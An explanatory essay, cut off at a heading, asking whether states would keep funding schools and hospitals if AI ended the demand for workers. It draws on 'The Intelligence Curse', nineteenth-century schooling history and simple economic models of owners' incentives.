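# Would states keep providing health care and education if they no longer needed workers?

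## The claim that states would stop funding schools and hospitals

In rich countries the state pays for most schooling and most health care. Health spending in the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, was 9.3% of GDP in 2024, including what patients and private insurers pay (OECD, 2025). Public money covers about 80% of health spending in the European Union, according to The International's *OECD Report*, a news article on Austria's health system. At that rate, public health spending in the OECD would be a little over 7% of GDP. The OECD's *Education financing* puts spending on education, from primary school to university, at 4.9% of GDP in 2021. Some of that is private money too, and the public part is probably a little over 4%. Together the two services account for about a quarter of government spending.

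States spend on this scale partly because people who can read, calculate and stay well produce more and pay more tax. Several writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether that reason would still hold if machines did the work. They think provision depends on labor demand and fear that it would decline if labor demand did. Provision here means the health care and education that the state funds or supplies, judged by access and quality as well as by money spent. Labor demand means the willingness of employers, public or private, to pay people to work.

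### The argument and its premises

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make this claim in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays on what would follow once AI can do most jobs. They start from the premise that states, companies and other "powerful actors" look after ordinary people because people bring in money, usually as taxes or profits, and because they can affect who stays in power, by voting or threatening revolt. Drago and Laine expressly exclude kindness as a motive. In their view, a government builds schools and safety nets because it depends on taxing what its citizens produce.

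The next premise is that AI becomes the state's source of revenue. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD state's revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine expect that share to rise until public budgets resemble those of oil producers such as Norway, where oil supplies about 30% of state revenue, or Saudi Arabia, where it supplies 75%. The state would then recoup what it spent on data centers and power stations, but not what it spent on training workers. Competition between states strengthens the incentive to spend less on people, because a country that taxes its AI companies heavily to support its people may fall behind one that does not.

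People could still vote and riot, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why both might matter less. The paper argues that states' need for citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers pushed governments toward public education and wider political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and the army. Those people can refuse orders, and a ruler takes a risk by mistreating their families. Automated surveillance and autonomous weapons would weaken both checks, and might let a government break up a protest movement before it grew large enough to matter.

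The step about elections is less secure. A ballot counts the same whatever tax the voter pays, so the argument holds only if something else weakens voting. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that politicians would rely on AI systems to advise on laws and write them, that citizens would find the results hard to follow, and that rulers would lose less by rolling back rights once citizens contributed little. These are reasonable conjectures, but they do not directly imply worse services. In the paper's milder scenario, citizens lose control of government while crime falls, tax revenue rises and public services become more efficient. Citizens would then have good hospitals but could not stop the government from cutting their funding.

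Drago and Laine conclude from these premises that states would have an incentive to cut public funding drastically. The cuts could begin before full automation, because firms and individuals have less reason to pay for training in a skill they expect machines to acquire. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Drago and Laine concede in *The Intelligence Curse* that having an incentive to cut funding does not mean that states will do so. Cultures, governments and institutions change slowly, but the essay argues that material incentives shape societies in the long run, as they did when farming and then industry changed what made a state successful. This concession makes the claim more plausible but harder to test, because a decade of steady school budgets would not refute it.

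A common objection is that some jobs will stay human because people want them to. Most parents would prefer a human teacher, for example. Drago and Laine agree that demand for human teachers would survive, but argue that nobody would have an incentive to fund the schools. Parents without wages could not pay, and the state could pay but would gain no revenue from doing so. This is a good answer to the claim that a preference for human teachers would protect schools by itself. But it works only if states pay for schools mainly to raise revenue, and governments already spend heavily on the many people who do not work.

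### The comparison with oil states

The name "intelligence curse" comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and leave more of their people poor than countries with varied economies. A ruler who can sell oil abroad has little need for a skilled, taxable population and, according to Drago and Laine, invests only enough to get the oil to port. They expect AI to have a stronger effect, since oil runs out and needs some human labor, while AI would keep improving and could also replace soldiers and officials. Their own evidence is mixed, as they acknowledge. They quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two poor autocracies that each came to earn slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman expanded its public services quickly, and child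 mortality there fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, a small circle around the president kept the money, and infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Norway, a stable democracy before it found oil, did better than either. Resource income made it possible for all three governments to neglect their people, but only Equatorial Guinea's fully did so. Eibl and Hertog attribute much of the difference between autocracies to whether rulers feared revolt. Drago and Laine reply that a frightened ruler can return to repression later, and that AI would give him better tools for it.

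### What "no labor demand" means

The argument is strongest if nobody would pay people to work at all. Economic models of very capable AI do not generally predict this. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) analyzes an economy in which computers can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. It separates bottleneck work, without which growth stalls (such as producing food and energy), from supplementary work, which can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows (such as hospitality and the arts). In the model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but may leave some supplementary work to people alone.

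Workers still earn wages in this economy because computing power has other uses. If copying an hour of a nurse's work takes $40 worth of computing, a hospital gains by hiring the nurse for less than $40 and will never pay more. The cost of the machine substitute therefore caps the wage without driving it to zero. Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before. A group of workers could always withdraw and produce in the old way, so an efficient economy must get at least as much value from their work as they would produce that way. The proof fails if people and machines compete for land or energy, and it applies only to workers' total wages, so pay in some trades could still fall.

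Restrepo argues that labor's share of income would tend to zero even as wages hold up. If half of all workers stopped working, he writes, "we would not be missed". He cites estimates that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that the world's computers might in the long run perform 10⁵⁴. Wages would reflect the computing power of a brain, while the economy would grow with total computing power, so wages would become a negligible part of it.

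Writers on this subject often treat two conditions as one. The first is that a state is AI-rich, meaning that its output and revenue come mainly from AI systems and the capital around them. Such a state might still have nearly full employment at decent pay. The second, stronger condition is that most citizens are economically idle, meaning that they are of working age and no employer would pay a living wage for their labor. (The term implies no fault.) Restrepo's model does not predict this, but it could happen if machine substitutes became very cheap, or if competition from data centers made land and energy too expensive for people on ordinary wages. The stronger condition is more useful for testing the claim about schools and hospitals because it removes the economic motive entirely, leaving only whatever other reasons states have to fund them.

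### Whether the money would be there

A state may stop paying for a service because it cannot afford it or because it no longer wants to. "The Intelligence Curse" is about the second reason, and it assumes that governments would be able to tax AI companies. This would require some changes to present tax systems, which rely on taxing wages.

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, calculate that EU countries tax labor income at 37.0% on average and capital income at 19.6%. Each euro that moves from wages to profits thus costs the treasury about 17 cents. In their main scenario, capital takes over a further 5% of tasks in the market sector and 2.5% in public services, and output grows by about an eighth. The state's deficit shrinks by 1.5% of value added if it holds services constant in real terms, but widens by nearly 1% if services grow as fast as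 a richer public wants. At current tax rates, Europe could therefore afford its existing schools and hospitals after automation on this scale, but not all the improvement people would expect. If foreigners own the new capital, even constant services strain the budget. Everyone also stays employed in the model, so its scenario is far from one in which workers are no longer needed.

For that more distant case, Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out which taxes could replace those on wages. They show that a labor tax can raise at most a share (1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)) of output, where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when taxes rise. This maximum falls to zero as α approaches 1. If labor earned 5% of income, a labor tax would raise less than 5% of output at any rate. Korinek and Lockwood would turn first to consumption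 taxes, which apply to people's spending whether the money comes from wages, dividends or public transfers. A consumption tax alone would need a rate of roughly 37.5% to collect what the United States collects now, about 25% of GDP. If AI systems later used most resources for purposes other than human consumption, the state would have to tax AI capital directly.

Capital can move abroad, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that taxing it may require agreement between countries. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, report that Virginia's legislators have already approved a tax tied to the electricity that data centers use, and that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, to start a public wealth fund. ITIF (2026), an American think tank that studies technology policy, considers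 such changes premature because it expects most displaced workers to find new occupations. If ITIF is right, states will keep their tax base and an economic reason to fund schooling. Otherwise, the obstacles to raising money look more political than technical, and a government that does not want to fund schools would have less reason to overcome them.

### What would count as decline

The phrase "stop funding" suggests abolition, in which the state closes its schools or stops paying for treatment. Provision can also erode more slowly, without a minister having to announce a closure, when a government freezes a budget while costs rise or tightens the rules on who qualifies. Political scientists use the word "retrenchment" for both this erosion and deliberate cuts. Even if spending holds up, quality can fall, with pupils learning less or patients waiting longer.

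Budget shares are a poor guide to whether states are withdrawing support from schools and hospitals. Education's share of government spending in OECD countries fell from 10.9% in 2015 to 10.1% in 2022, according to the OECD's *Key system-level indicators of education finance*, but spending per student rose over the same period. If AI made the economy grow quickly, spending on a service could fall a great deal as a share of GDP while the service still improved.

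### A test for whether a service continues

Whatever form the decline took, somebody would have to decide on it or let it happen. A simple inequality sets out what those people weigh. A service continues as long as

value from work + order + votes + moral concern + political cost of cutting > price

with every term measured by what it is worth to those who decide, who may be an electorate, a cabinet or one man. Nobody can put exact figures on most of these terms. The inequality is useful for asking which of them would disappear along with labor demand.

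The value from work corresponds to the productivist motive, under which governments provide services because healthy, educated people produce more and pay more tax. Order covers both the control motive, which is to use services, especially schooling, to shape or supervise behavior, and the legitimacy motive, which is to provide services so that people accept the government's rule and do not rebel. Votes matter where people have political voice, meaning that they can punish rulers who ignore them. Moral concern is the humanitarian motive, under which decision-makers value the welfare of pupils and patients for its own sake. The difficulty of cutting services reflects path dependence, the tendency of a policy to continue because earlier choices have made it hard to reverse. Path dependence is not strictly a motive, but it can keep a hospital open after the motives for funding it have faded.

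Only the work term is easy to calculate. Suppose a school year costs $12,000, close to the OECD averages of $11,900 for a primary pupil and $13,300 for a secondary student, and raises the pupil's later earnings by $3,200 a year for 40 years. If the state taxes those earnings at 30%, it gains $960 a year. At a discount rate of 3%, which accounts for later money being worth less, the 40 payments are worth 960 × (1 − 1.03⁻⁴⁰)/0.03, or about $22,000, at the start of the pupil's career. If that career begins ten years after the school year, the payments are worth about $16,500 at the time of the school year, which is still more than it cost.

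The financial return on a school year could disappear before wages did. If a government could earn 8% by investing in AI instead, and discounted at that rate, the same payments would be worth about $11,400 even with no delay. That is less than the $12,000 the year costs, so it would lose money even though the pupil's pay had not changed. With no wages, the year would return nothing. Keeping order, winning votes, moral concern and the cost of making cuts would then have to justify the full $12,000, or whatever lower price AI teaching made possible.

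Ministries usually decide whether to fund an extra year, a subject, a smaller class size or a drug, rather than schooling or health care as a whole, and the inequality applies to each of these separately. A government that had lost only its productivist motive would look first for cuts in whatever it had been funding only for employers, such as technical courses that few people would take for their own sake. It might not cut primary schools or emergency wards at all.

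## Employers' demand for skilled workers and the spread of mass schooling

The claim that states will neglect schools once machines do the work rests partly on the historical view that governments educated workers because industry needed them. If that is right, a state that no longer needs workers loses its original reason for building schools. Nineteenth-century Europe is a good place to test this view, because factories, schools and voting rights arrived in a different order in different countries.

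### Why a factory owner might pay for other people's children

*Das Human-Kapital* (Galor and Moav, 2006) sets out the employers' case most fully. The two economists argue that falling profits gave factory owners a reason to educate workers. In their account, the owners acted out of self-interest and both classes gained. Marx, by contrast, had expected falling profits to drive owners to exploit workers harder, until the workers revolted.

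The argument begins with capital–skill complementarity, meaning that machines and other capital earn more when workers are more skilled. As a mill owner adds looms, each new one brings in less than the last, partly because people who can run, repair and supervise looms become scarce. More such people would raise the return on his existing looms.

He would also want the schooling spread widely. Each further year of teaching adds less to a pupil's later output than the year before, so the same budget produces more skill in total if it teaches many children to read than if it turns a few into scholars. Wide schooling also gave employers a larger pool from which to choose foremen and managers.

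Parents who earned barely enough to live on could not pay for this schooling, and no bank would lend against a child's future wages. A single employer had little reason to pay either, since a worker who learned to read could take that skill to a competitor. James Kitson, a Leeds ironmaster, told a parliamentary committee in 1867–68 that manufacturers who founded schools "would be doing it in order that others may reap the benefit". A tax solved both problems by making all employers help pay to educate the workforce they recruited from.

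Galor and Moav also give the argument a mathematical form. Output is Y = A·Kᵅ·H¹⁻ᵅ, where K is the stock of machines, H the total skill of the workforce, A the level of technology and α capital's share of income. Write k for K/H, the amount of machinery per unit of skill. Money invested in machines earns αAkᵅ⁻¹ per unit. The first unit spent on teaching creates γ units of skill, each of which earns (1 − α)Akᵅ. Teaching is therefore the better investment when

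k > α / ((1 − α)γ)

If α is one-third and γ is one-half, the threshold is k = 1. In a country with half a unit of machinery per unit of skill, the first money spent on teaching would then earn half as much as money spent on machines, and even workers would want no school tax. With two units, it would earn twice as much, and everyone would want the tax. Owners and workers agree because capital and labor each receive a fixed share of output under this formula, so the tax that maximizes output also maximizes both incomes. Galor and Moav note that the poor would want a higher school tax than the rich if machines could replace skill more easily. The threshold also rises without limit as α approaches 1, so owners of capital that needs very little labor would have much less reason to agree to the tax.

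### Schools and votes in England

England built its first factories without educating the people who worked in them. Investment rose from 6% of output in 1760 to 11.7% in 1831, while the state spent almost nothing on literacy. Even in 1841, only 4.9% of male workers and 2.2% of female workers held jobs that strictly required them to read.

Galor and Moav place the change in the following decades, when foreign competition began to worry manufacturers. England had won most of the prizes at the international exhibition of 1851, but at the Paris exhibition of 1867 Britain led in only 10 of 90 classes of manufactures. Lyon Playfair, one of the jurors, reported that his colleagues blamed the lack of industrial education. W. E. Forster, who oversaw education for the government, told the House of Commons that industrial prosperity depended on providing elementary schools quickly. The Education Act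 of 1870 made the government responsible for ensuring that every child could have an elementary education, but it did not make schooling free or compulsory. The share of children aged 5–14 in primary school rose from 11% in 1855 to 25% in 1870 and 74% in 1900.

Galor and Moav use the timing of events to argue against a rival explanation, that workers won the vote and used it to demand schools. Working-class voters did not form a majority in all urban counties until 1884, fourteen years after the Act, and by then more than half of children were already in primary school. Elementary schools generally charged fees until 1891, which suggests to Galor and Moav that workers' votes affected who paid for schooling but not whether the country had it.

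The dates are not decisive, because Parliament had nearly doubled the electorate in 1867. The politicians of 1870 therefore had many new voters to please, even if workers were still a minority. The enrollment figures may also exaggerate the change. Galor and Moav themselves report that about 65% of men were literate in the first phase of industrialization, so many must have learned to read outside the schools that these statistics count. Part of the later rise in enrollment probably came from the state taking over existing teaching.

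A more direct test is to look at which politicians voted for schools. MPs passed the earlier education bills by voice vote, with no record of how each MP voted, so Galor and Moav used the vote on the Balfour Act of 1902, which consolidated the national system and created state secondary schools. Of 562 MPs, 221 voted for it, 115 against and 226 abstained. For the 455 Liberals and Conservatives with usable records, Galor and Moav tested whether support was stronger in counties where more people worked in skilled occupations. They used an ordered probit, which estimates how strongly each factor moves an MP along a scale from opposing to abstaining to supporting.

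The coefficient on skilled employment was 5.73 when they controlled only for the county's income. It fell to 4.18 when they added the share of religious nonconformists, who disliked the role the Act gave the Church of England, and to 2.62 when they added party, where it was significant only at the 10% level. Party mattered far more than skilled employment, since being a Liberal had a coefficient of −1.74, and a Liberal's county would have needed about 66 percentage points more skilled employment to offset that.

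Galor and Moav reply that skilled counties elected more Conservatives, so skill influenced the vote partly through which party won the seat. They also found no similar pattern in a vote on income tax that year, which makes it less likely that MPs from these counties voted alike on everything. But their measure of skill comes from a category of "middle class" occupations that includes shopkeeping, insurance and the professions as well as engineering. The result may therefore reflect middle-class parents who wanted secondary schools for their own children as much as employers who wanted staff. The evidence is modest and concerns the extension of an existing school system.

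### Landowners who wanted workers to stay put

Some employers, such as landowners, had little use for skilled workers. Galor, Moav and Vollrath (2009), in *Inequality in Landownership, the Emergence of Human-Capital Promoting Institutions*, model an economy in which schooling makes people more productive in factories but not on farms, which use only land and raw labor. In the model, educated workers leave for the towns, which raises farm wages and reduces the rent from land. Frederick II of Prussia warned in 1779 that country children who learned too much would "run off to the cities to become secretaries".

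The model predicts that schools get less money where a few people own most of the land, if those people have political influence. Galor and colleagues tested this on American states in the early twentieth century, when the states were building high schools, and found that education spending was lower where landownership was more concentrated.

Galor (2011), in *Inequality, Human Capital Formation and the Process of Development*, places this resistance within a longer account of economic development. While machinery was the main source of growth, inequality helped growth by putting money in the hands of people who saved and invested it. Once skill became the main source, inequality held growth back because poor families could not pay to educate talented children. On this view, the rich had a material interest in other people's schooling only from a certain stage of development, and a later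 change in technology could presumably end that interest.

The landowners are an imperfect model for the owners of AI. They obstructed schools because they depended on cheap farm labor that could not leave. A company whose data centers employ almost nobody might resent paying for schools, but it would have no comparable reason to keep people uneducated.

### Paying for workers' health

Employers also gain from healthy workers, as long as sick ones are costly to replace. Debswana, a diamond mining company in Botswana owned equally by the government and De Beers, is an unusually well-documented example. A 1999 survey found that 28% of its workforce had HIV, and in 2001 the company began giving workers and their spouses free antiretroviral drugs, which suppress the virus.

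Habyarimana, Mbakile and Pop-Eleches (2007), in *HIV/AIDS, ARV Treatment and Worker Absenteeism*, matched the program's medical records to almost 200,000 absences among 7,661 workers. (Mbakile worked for the company.) From five years to one year before treatment, patients missed no more work than their colleagues. In the year before they started the drugs, they missed about 20 days, including a peak of 5 in the last month. Their absences fell sharply within 6 to 12 months of starting treatment, and for up to four years afterward they came to work about as regularly as their colleagues.

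The treatment restored people's ability to work, but a firm would not necessarily profit by paying for it. If a new recruit would soon be about as productive as the patient, the firm gains little by keeping the patient alive and at work. The published version of the study, *The Impact of HIV/AIDS and ARV Treatment on Worker Absenteeism* (2010), applies this reasoning to a typical African manufacturing firm, rather than to Debswana, and estimates that the firm would recover 8–22% of the cost of treatment.

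Mining companies have done better. *The Impact of Company-Level ART Provision to a Mining Workforce* projects that HIV treatment at several South African coal mines will reduce the company's total HIV costs by 6% over 20 years. *HIV treatment and worker absenteeism* follows 1,924 employees of a large South African mining company between 2009 and 2017. Eighteen months after starting treatment, they missed about one fewer day of work a month than they would have without it. By the study's figures for wages and drug costs, the reduction in absences alone saves mines in several African countries more than the treatment costs.

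Most of the coal company's savings, however, came from paying less in death and ill-health retirement benefits, and the next largest part came from lower medical bills. Productivity contributed less. The company saved this money because it had already taken on obligations to workers who fell ill. An employer without such obligations would have had less financial reason to treat them. A government recovers more than a single firm does, since it can tax the patient wherever he works next, but its gain also depends on there being work for him.

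### Schools that came before factories

The timing of early mass schooling fits poorly with the idea that employers' demand for skilled workers caused it. Frederick II extended compulsory schooling to rural Prussia by decree in 1763, well before the country industrialized. Officials at that time saw education mainly as a way to unify the state. England, the first country to industrialize, set up a national school system nearly half a century after its continental neighbors.

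Galor and Moav concede that religion, social control, national cohesion and military efficiency, among other motives, lay behind early schooling, and that its extent in each country had no necessary connection with industry. They think the demand for skills became the main motive only in the second half of the nineteenth century.

By 1850, about 51% of French children aged 5–14 were already in primary school. Industrial demand for skilled workers may help to explain why that figure reached 86% by 1901, but it cannot easily explain how it reached 51%. This weakens the argument that the early schooling laws achieved little until employers wanted them to work, although Prussia did struggle to enforce its decrees, because landlords were hard to tax and families needed what their children earned.

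Voting rights do not explain the start of mass schooling either. In Europe and Latin America, central governments began to fund, run or regulate primary schools about a century, on average, before their countries became democracies. Data on 109 countries from 1820 to 2010 show that in those that eventually became democracies, about 70% of children were already in primary school just before the change. Enrollment kept rising afterward, by about 30 percentage points relative to each country's own past. But it was rising in autocracies too, and after accounting for that worldwide trend, the average effect of democracy is indistinguishable from zero. The data are consistent with an average gain of at most about 6 points.

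Countries varied around that average. Uruguay had most of its children in primary school before it became a democracy, and enrollment barely rose afterward. Enrollment rose considerably in Chile, where most children were not in primary school before democratization. Only about a quarter of the countries that democratized were like Chile. In the rest, the majority already had primary schooling, and democracy tended to expand secondary education instead.

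These figures support Galor and Moav over the view that mass schooling resulted from workers' votes, but they do not show that employers were responsible. Prussian and French rulers spoke of loyalty, obedience and a common language, and Argentine and Chilean elites hoped to shape the moral character of the poor. Some autocrats did want skilled labor. Soviet planners expanded primary schooling in the 1920s and 1930s partly to staff new industries, and China's Communist government did the same in the 1950s. The state was the main employer in both countries, so demand for labor could promote schooling without lobbying by factory owners. Both governments also used schools to teach loyalty, so it is hard to say how much schooling they would have provided for production alone.

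### French factories as taxpayers

Industry could also help schools even when employers did not need their pupils as workers. *Industrial activities and primary schooling in early nineteenth-century France* (Montalbo, 2018) covers 8,129 towns and villages in 1833, when the new Guizot Law was about to oblige those with more than 500 inhabitants to open a school for boys. About 59% already had a school, and 12% had a factory with more than ten workers.

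Schools were more common in places with factories, but prosperity might explain both. Montalbo therefore used deposits of iron, coal and copper to isolate the effect of industry, since these attract employers whether or not residents care about education. Montalbo estimated that having a factory raised the chance of having a school by between 33 and 40 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise (significant only at the 10% level) and mostly reflects mining, so it may not hold for textile towns.

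Local taxes linked factories to schooling. Factories paid a business tax that added to municipal revenue, and councils spent some of the money on teachers. Before any law required it, 53% of places with a factory paid a teacher a fixed salary, compared with 37% of those without one.

In places with a school and fewer than 2,000 people, winter attendance was lower where there was a factory (about 8 pupils per 100 inhabitants) than where there was none (about 10.5). The gap shrank to about half a pupil after Montalbo allowed for other differences between places, but it was larger in industries that hired many children. In a later summary of his results, *The impact of industrialisation on education*, Montalbo writes that industry and schooling began to reinforce each other only in the second half of the century, which is also when Galor and Moav think employers began to press for schools.

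Some evidence suggests the change came earlier. Montalbo reports that Franck and Galor found that French departments (regions roughly the size of an English county) with more steam engines in the 1840s later had more teachers and more literate conscripts. The two findings are compatible, because employers across a steam-powered region might have needed more clerks and mechanics overall even while families in the villages around its mills sent their children to work.

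The French councils taxed an industry that had little use for educated workers and spent part of the revenue on schools. This is an encouraging precedent for the case of AI. A state could tax data centers and spend part of the revenue on schools, provided that its voters or rulers had a reason to want schools other than a need for educated workers.

### American high schools and parents' hopes

In the United States, employers' demand for skill seems to have expanded schooling largely through families. Goldin and Katz (2011), in *Mass Secondary Schooling and the State*, report that the share of young people enrolled in secondary school rose from 18% in 1910 to 71% in 1940, while the share who graduated rose from 9% to 51%. The federal government had little to do with this growth. The country had almost 130,000 school districts in 1932, and local communities made most of the decisions and paid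 most of the costs.

Compulsory schooling laws became stricter in the same decades. Goldin and Katz compared states that changed their laws at different times and found only a modest effect on enrollment, although historians have often given the laws much of the credit for its growth. In Goldin and Katz's earlier work, enrollment was higher in states with more income and wealth and in more homogeneous communities, and lower where teenagers could easily find jobs.

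Galor and Moav accept that American employers had little incentive to campaign for local schools, because a graduate could take a job in another county. Employers still influenced schooling through the jobs they offered. They wanted office workers who could type and keep accounts, and by the late 1910s those with more advanced factories wanted manual workers who knew algebra and could read mechanical drawings. Parents who hoped their children would get such jobs had a good reason to support local school taxes.

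If nobody hired graduates, parents who value schooling for the jobs it leads to would lose that reason to support it, just as employers would lose theirs. The productivist motive therefore extends beyond business, and losing it could weaken support for schools among ordinary voters too. But demand for labor also kept children out of school, both in American towns with plenty of work for teenagers and in French villages with mills. A child with no prospect of a job would have less to gain from studying, but would also give up no wages to do it.

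### Starting schools and extending them

Employers' influence is clearest in technical and secondary education. French industrialists formed societies that paid for schools of chemistry, design and mechanical weaving. Dutch entrepreneurs funded industrial schools from the 1830s and later persuaded the state to support them. In Prussia, schools that emphasized mathematics and science gradually spread, and secondary enrollment grew sixfold between 1870 and 1911. German manufacturers offered universities money to do more technical training and applied research. Judging by these cases and the American high schools, demand for skills probably drove much of the expansion beyond the primary years. It probably also hastened the spread of primary schooling after about 1850, but it had little to do with the decision to begin it.

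Rulers have thus founded elementary schools without much need for educated workers, and a future government might keep such schools going for similar reasons. But it would have to pay much more for them. The Guizot Law set a teacher's minimum salary at 200 francs a year, and many pupils came only in winter, when they had no farm work to do. A rich state today spends about $12,000 a year on each primary pupil. Wanting loyal subjects who could read was reason enough to fund the village schools of the 1830s, but it might not justify twelve years of modern schooling for every child.

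## What owners of AI would gain from educating and treating people they do not employ

A nineteenth-century mill owner could profit from a school tax because looms were more profitable when skilled people ran them. Some AI systems are also more profitable when skilled people work with them, so their owners have a similar reason to want good schools. But if the systems could do the skilled work themselves, owners could get more of it by buying more machines.

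### How the gain from schooling disappears

A small example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that output is

K^(1/3) × (H + M)^(2/3)

where K is equipment and buildings, H is the total skill of the workforce and M is machine labor. This is the formula Galor and Moav used for an industrial economy, with capital's share set at one-third and machine labor added. Because the formula adds H and M together, a unit of machine labor does exactly what a unit of human skill does. Capitalists own both K and M, and each unit of K, H or M earns what one more unit would add to output.

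With K = 8, H = 1 and no machine labor, output is 2, and capitalists receive a third of it, about 0.67. If schooling doubles H, output rises to 3.17 and the capitalists' third to 1.06. They would therefore pay up to 0.39 for the schooling, and if it cost 0.2, they could pay for all of it and still gain.

Adding 100 units of machine labor raises output to about 43.4, of which capitalists receive 43.1. Doubling H now raises their income by only about 0.001. Skilled people still make the equipment more productive, which adds 0.095 to its earnings, but they also compete with machine labor, which earns 0.094 less. Someone who owned only machine labor would lose about a third of 1% of their income from other people's schooling, which gives them little reason to campaign against it.

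Paying for schools also takes a smaller share of capitalists' income. A school bill of 0.2 is 30% of their income before the machines arrive and less than 0.5% afterward. The table shows some intermediate cases.

| Machine labor (M) | Capitalists' income before schooling | Their gain if H doubles | School bill of 0.2 as a share of income | Gain minus bill, as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
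| 0 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 30% | +29% |
| 1 | 2.12 | 0.19 | 9% | −0.3% |
| 3 | 4.20 | 0.09 | 5% | −2.6% |
| 10 | 9.29 | 0.03 | 2% | −1.9% |
| 100 | 43.09 | 0.001 | 0.5% | −0.5% |

Capitalists who care only about their own income will refuse to pay once they gain so little, because a bill of 0.2 exceeds a gain of 0.001 however rich they are. If they have any other reason to pay, the lighter burden makes them more likely to do so. Someone mildly concerned about other people's children might give up 0.5% of their income for them, but probably not 30%.

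However, once there is as much machine labor as human skill, the schooling returns slightly less to owners than they pay for it, and it still costs them 9% of their income. Their net cost as a share of income is highest when there is about three times as much machine labor as human skill. If the example is representative, owners would resist school taxes most partway through automation, before they had become rich enough not to notice the cost.

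Schooling would still be a good investment for the country as a whole. Even with 100 units of machine labor, doubling H raises output by 0.286, which is more than the 0.2 it costs. Nearly all of the added output goes to the workers, but they could hardly afford the schooling, which would cost 70% of what they earned before it. A government that taxed wages at 30% would recover less than half of the cost.

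Workers are this poor because they compete with machines for a fixed stock of equipment, so Restrepo's result that total wages would not fall does not apply. If the stock grew as fast as machine labor, wages would return to their old level, but capitalists would still gain less than 0.01 from the schooling.

The same reasoning applies to medical care, because illness also reduces H. A mining company that treats its workers avoids having to replace some of them, but a company without workers gets no such benefit. Its owners would still want to control contagious diseases that could reach them, which gives them a reason to fund vaccination but little reason to fund treatments such as hip replacements.

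### Carvalho on the end of mutual dependence

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) argues that economic and political elites had good reason to expand public education and health care because capital and labor have always needed each other. Elites also accepted democracy and welfare programs to prevent strikes and riots, which endangered them and stopped production. If AI and humanoid robots replaced human workers, elites would have "no material interest in the health, productivity, or welfare of the population". They might then roll back public schooling, health care and pensions, and would have no incentive to support a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

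For this outcome, machines would have to take over physical work as well as thinking, and leave displaced workers no better tasks to move into. Unrest would also have to become less of a threat, which Carvalho thinks could happen through surveillance and immersive virtual worlds.

Elites would also have to withdraw from everyone else. Feudal lords were harsh, but they lived among the stewards, clerks and blacksmiths they depended on. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory and converts it to make robots, which grow the family's food and run its household. The family would no longer need to deal with outsiders, and the state would have no wages or sales to tax. This could happen even if AI were cheap and widely available rather than controlled by a few companies, because people who already had capital could use it to do without workers.

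Carvalho calls this scenario a "tail risk", meaning a very bad outcome that may be unlikely but is worth preparing for. He accepts that AI might instead bring abundance and freedom, and proposes safeguards such as choosing some legislators by lot.

His argument supports the claim about basic income better than the claim about schools. People who gain nothing from a program have no selfish reason to start it, but they will dismantle an existing one only if they also think the savings are worth a fight. In the example with 100 units of machine labor, abolishing schools would save capitalists less than 0.5% of their income, while a basic income that restored workers' earlier earnings would cost them about 2.4%. These shares are small because capitalists become very rich in the example. Carvalho does not assume that measured output would grow, and if wealthy families stopped buying and selling,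 the state might struggle to collect even 0.5%.

### Paying people so that they can buy

People an owner does not employ may still be his customers. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) examines whether this would lead owners to support a basic income. Its model assumes that owners control policy, so any help for workers must serve some owner's interests.

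Each consumer in the model buys one unit of the most basic good, then one of the next most basic, until the money runs out. Each good has a single owner who controls its mass production. Before AI, these owners employ skilled staff, who form a middle class. AI then replaces the staff, skills lose their value, and everyone earns the same low wage for unskilled work. Makers of necessities save on staff and still sell to everyone, but makers of luxuries, meaning anything people buy only after the necessities, lose their customers.

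A made-up example shows how the interests of owners and workers differ. Suppose every good sells for $1 and costs 50 cents to make, and each worker earns $10. Each worker buys ten goods, and owners make $5 per worker. If the state then taxes profits at one-third and gives the proceeds to workers, each worker gets $2 more and buys twelve goods. Profits rise to $6 per worker before tax, but owners keep only $4.

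| | No tax | Profit tax of one-third |
|---|---|---|
| Goods each worker buys | 10 | 12 |
| Profit on each of the first ten goods, after tax | 50 cents | 33 cents |
| Profit on the eleventh and twelfth goods, after tax | 0 | 33 cents each |
| All owners' profit per worker, after tax | $5 | $4 |

The makers of the eleventh and twelfth goods want the tax because they would sell nothing without it. The makers of the other ten oppose it because workers would buy their products anyway. Owners as a group lose $1, because they pay $2 in tax and get $2 back in extra sales but spend $1 making the extra goods. Saint-Paul proves more generally that owners' total profits fall as the tax rises.

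The outcome depends on how owners influence policy. If the maker of the twelfth good could set the tax himself, he would choose one-third, just enough for workers to afford his product. If owners compete by offering politicians money, the necessity makers can outbid him, because in the example the tax would cost them $1.67 per worker and earn the luxury makers only 67 cents. Lobbying therefore ends with no redistribution.

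Saint-Paul also considers owners who value staying in business for its own sake. If they value it enough, they may jointly pay to block AI, which would preserve the middle class that buys their products. But if AI went ahead, redistribution would still fall to zero unless owners valued staying in business at more than the cost of making the goods.

The customer motive also depends on workers earning some wages. In this model, AI replaces only skilled labor, and everyone still earns something from unskilled work. If the $10 wage fell to zero, workers would buy nothing, owners would make no profit from them, and a profit tax would raise no money to give workers. A real AI-rich state could tax profits from exports or from sales between companies. But the owners who earned those profits would not need ordinary people as customers, so they would have no commercial reason to support the tax.

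### Whether owners would gain as a group

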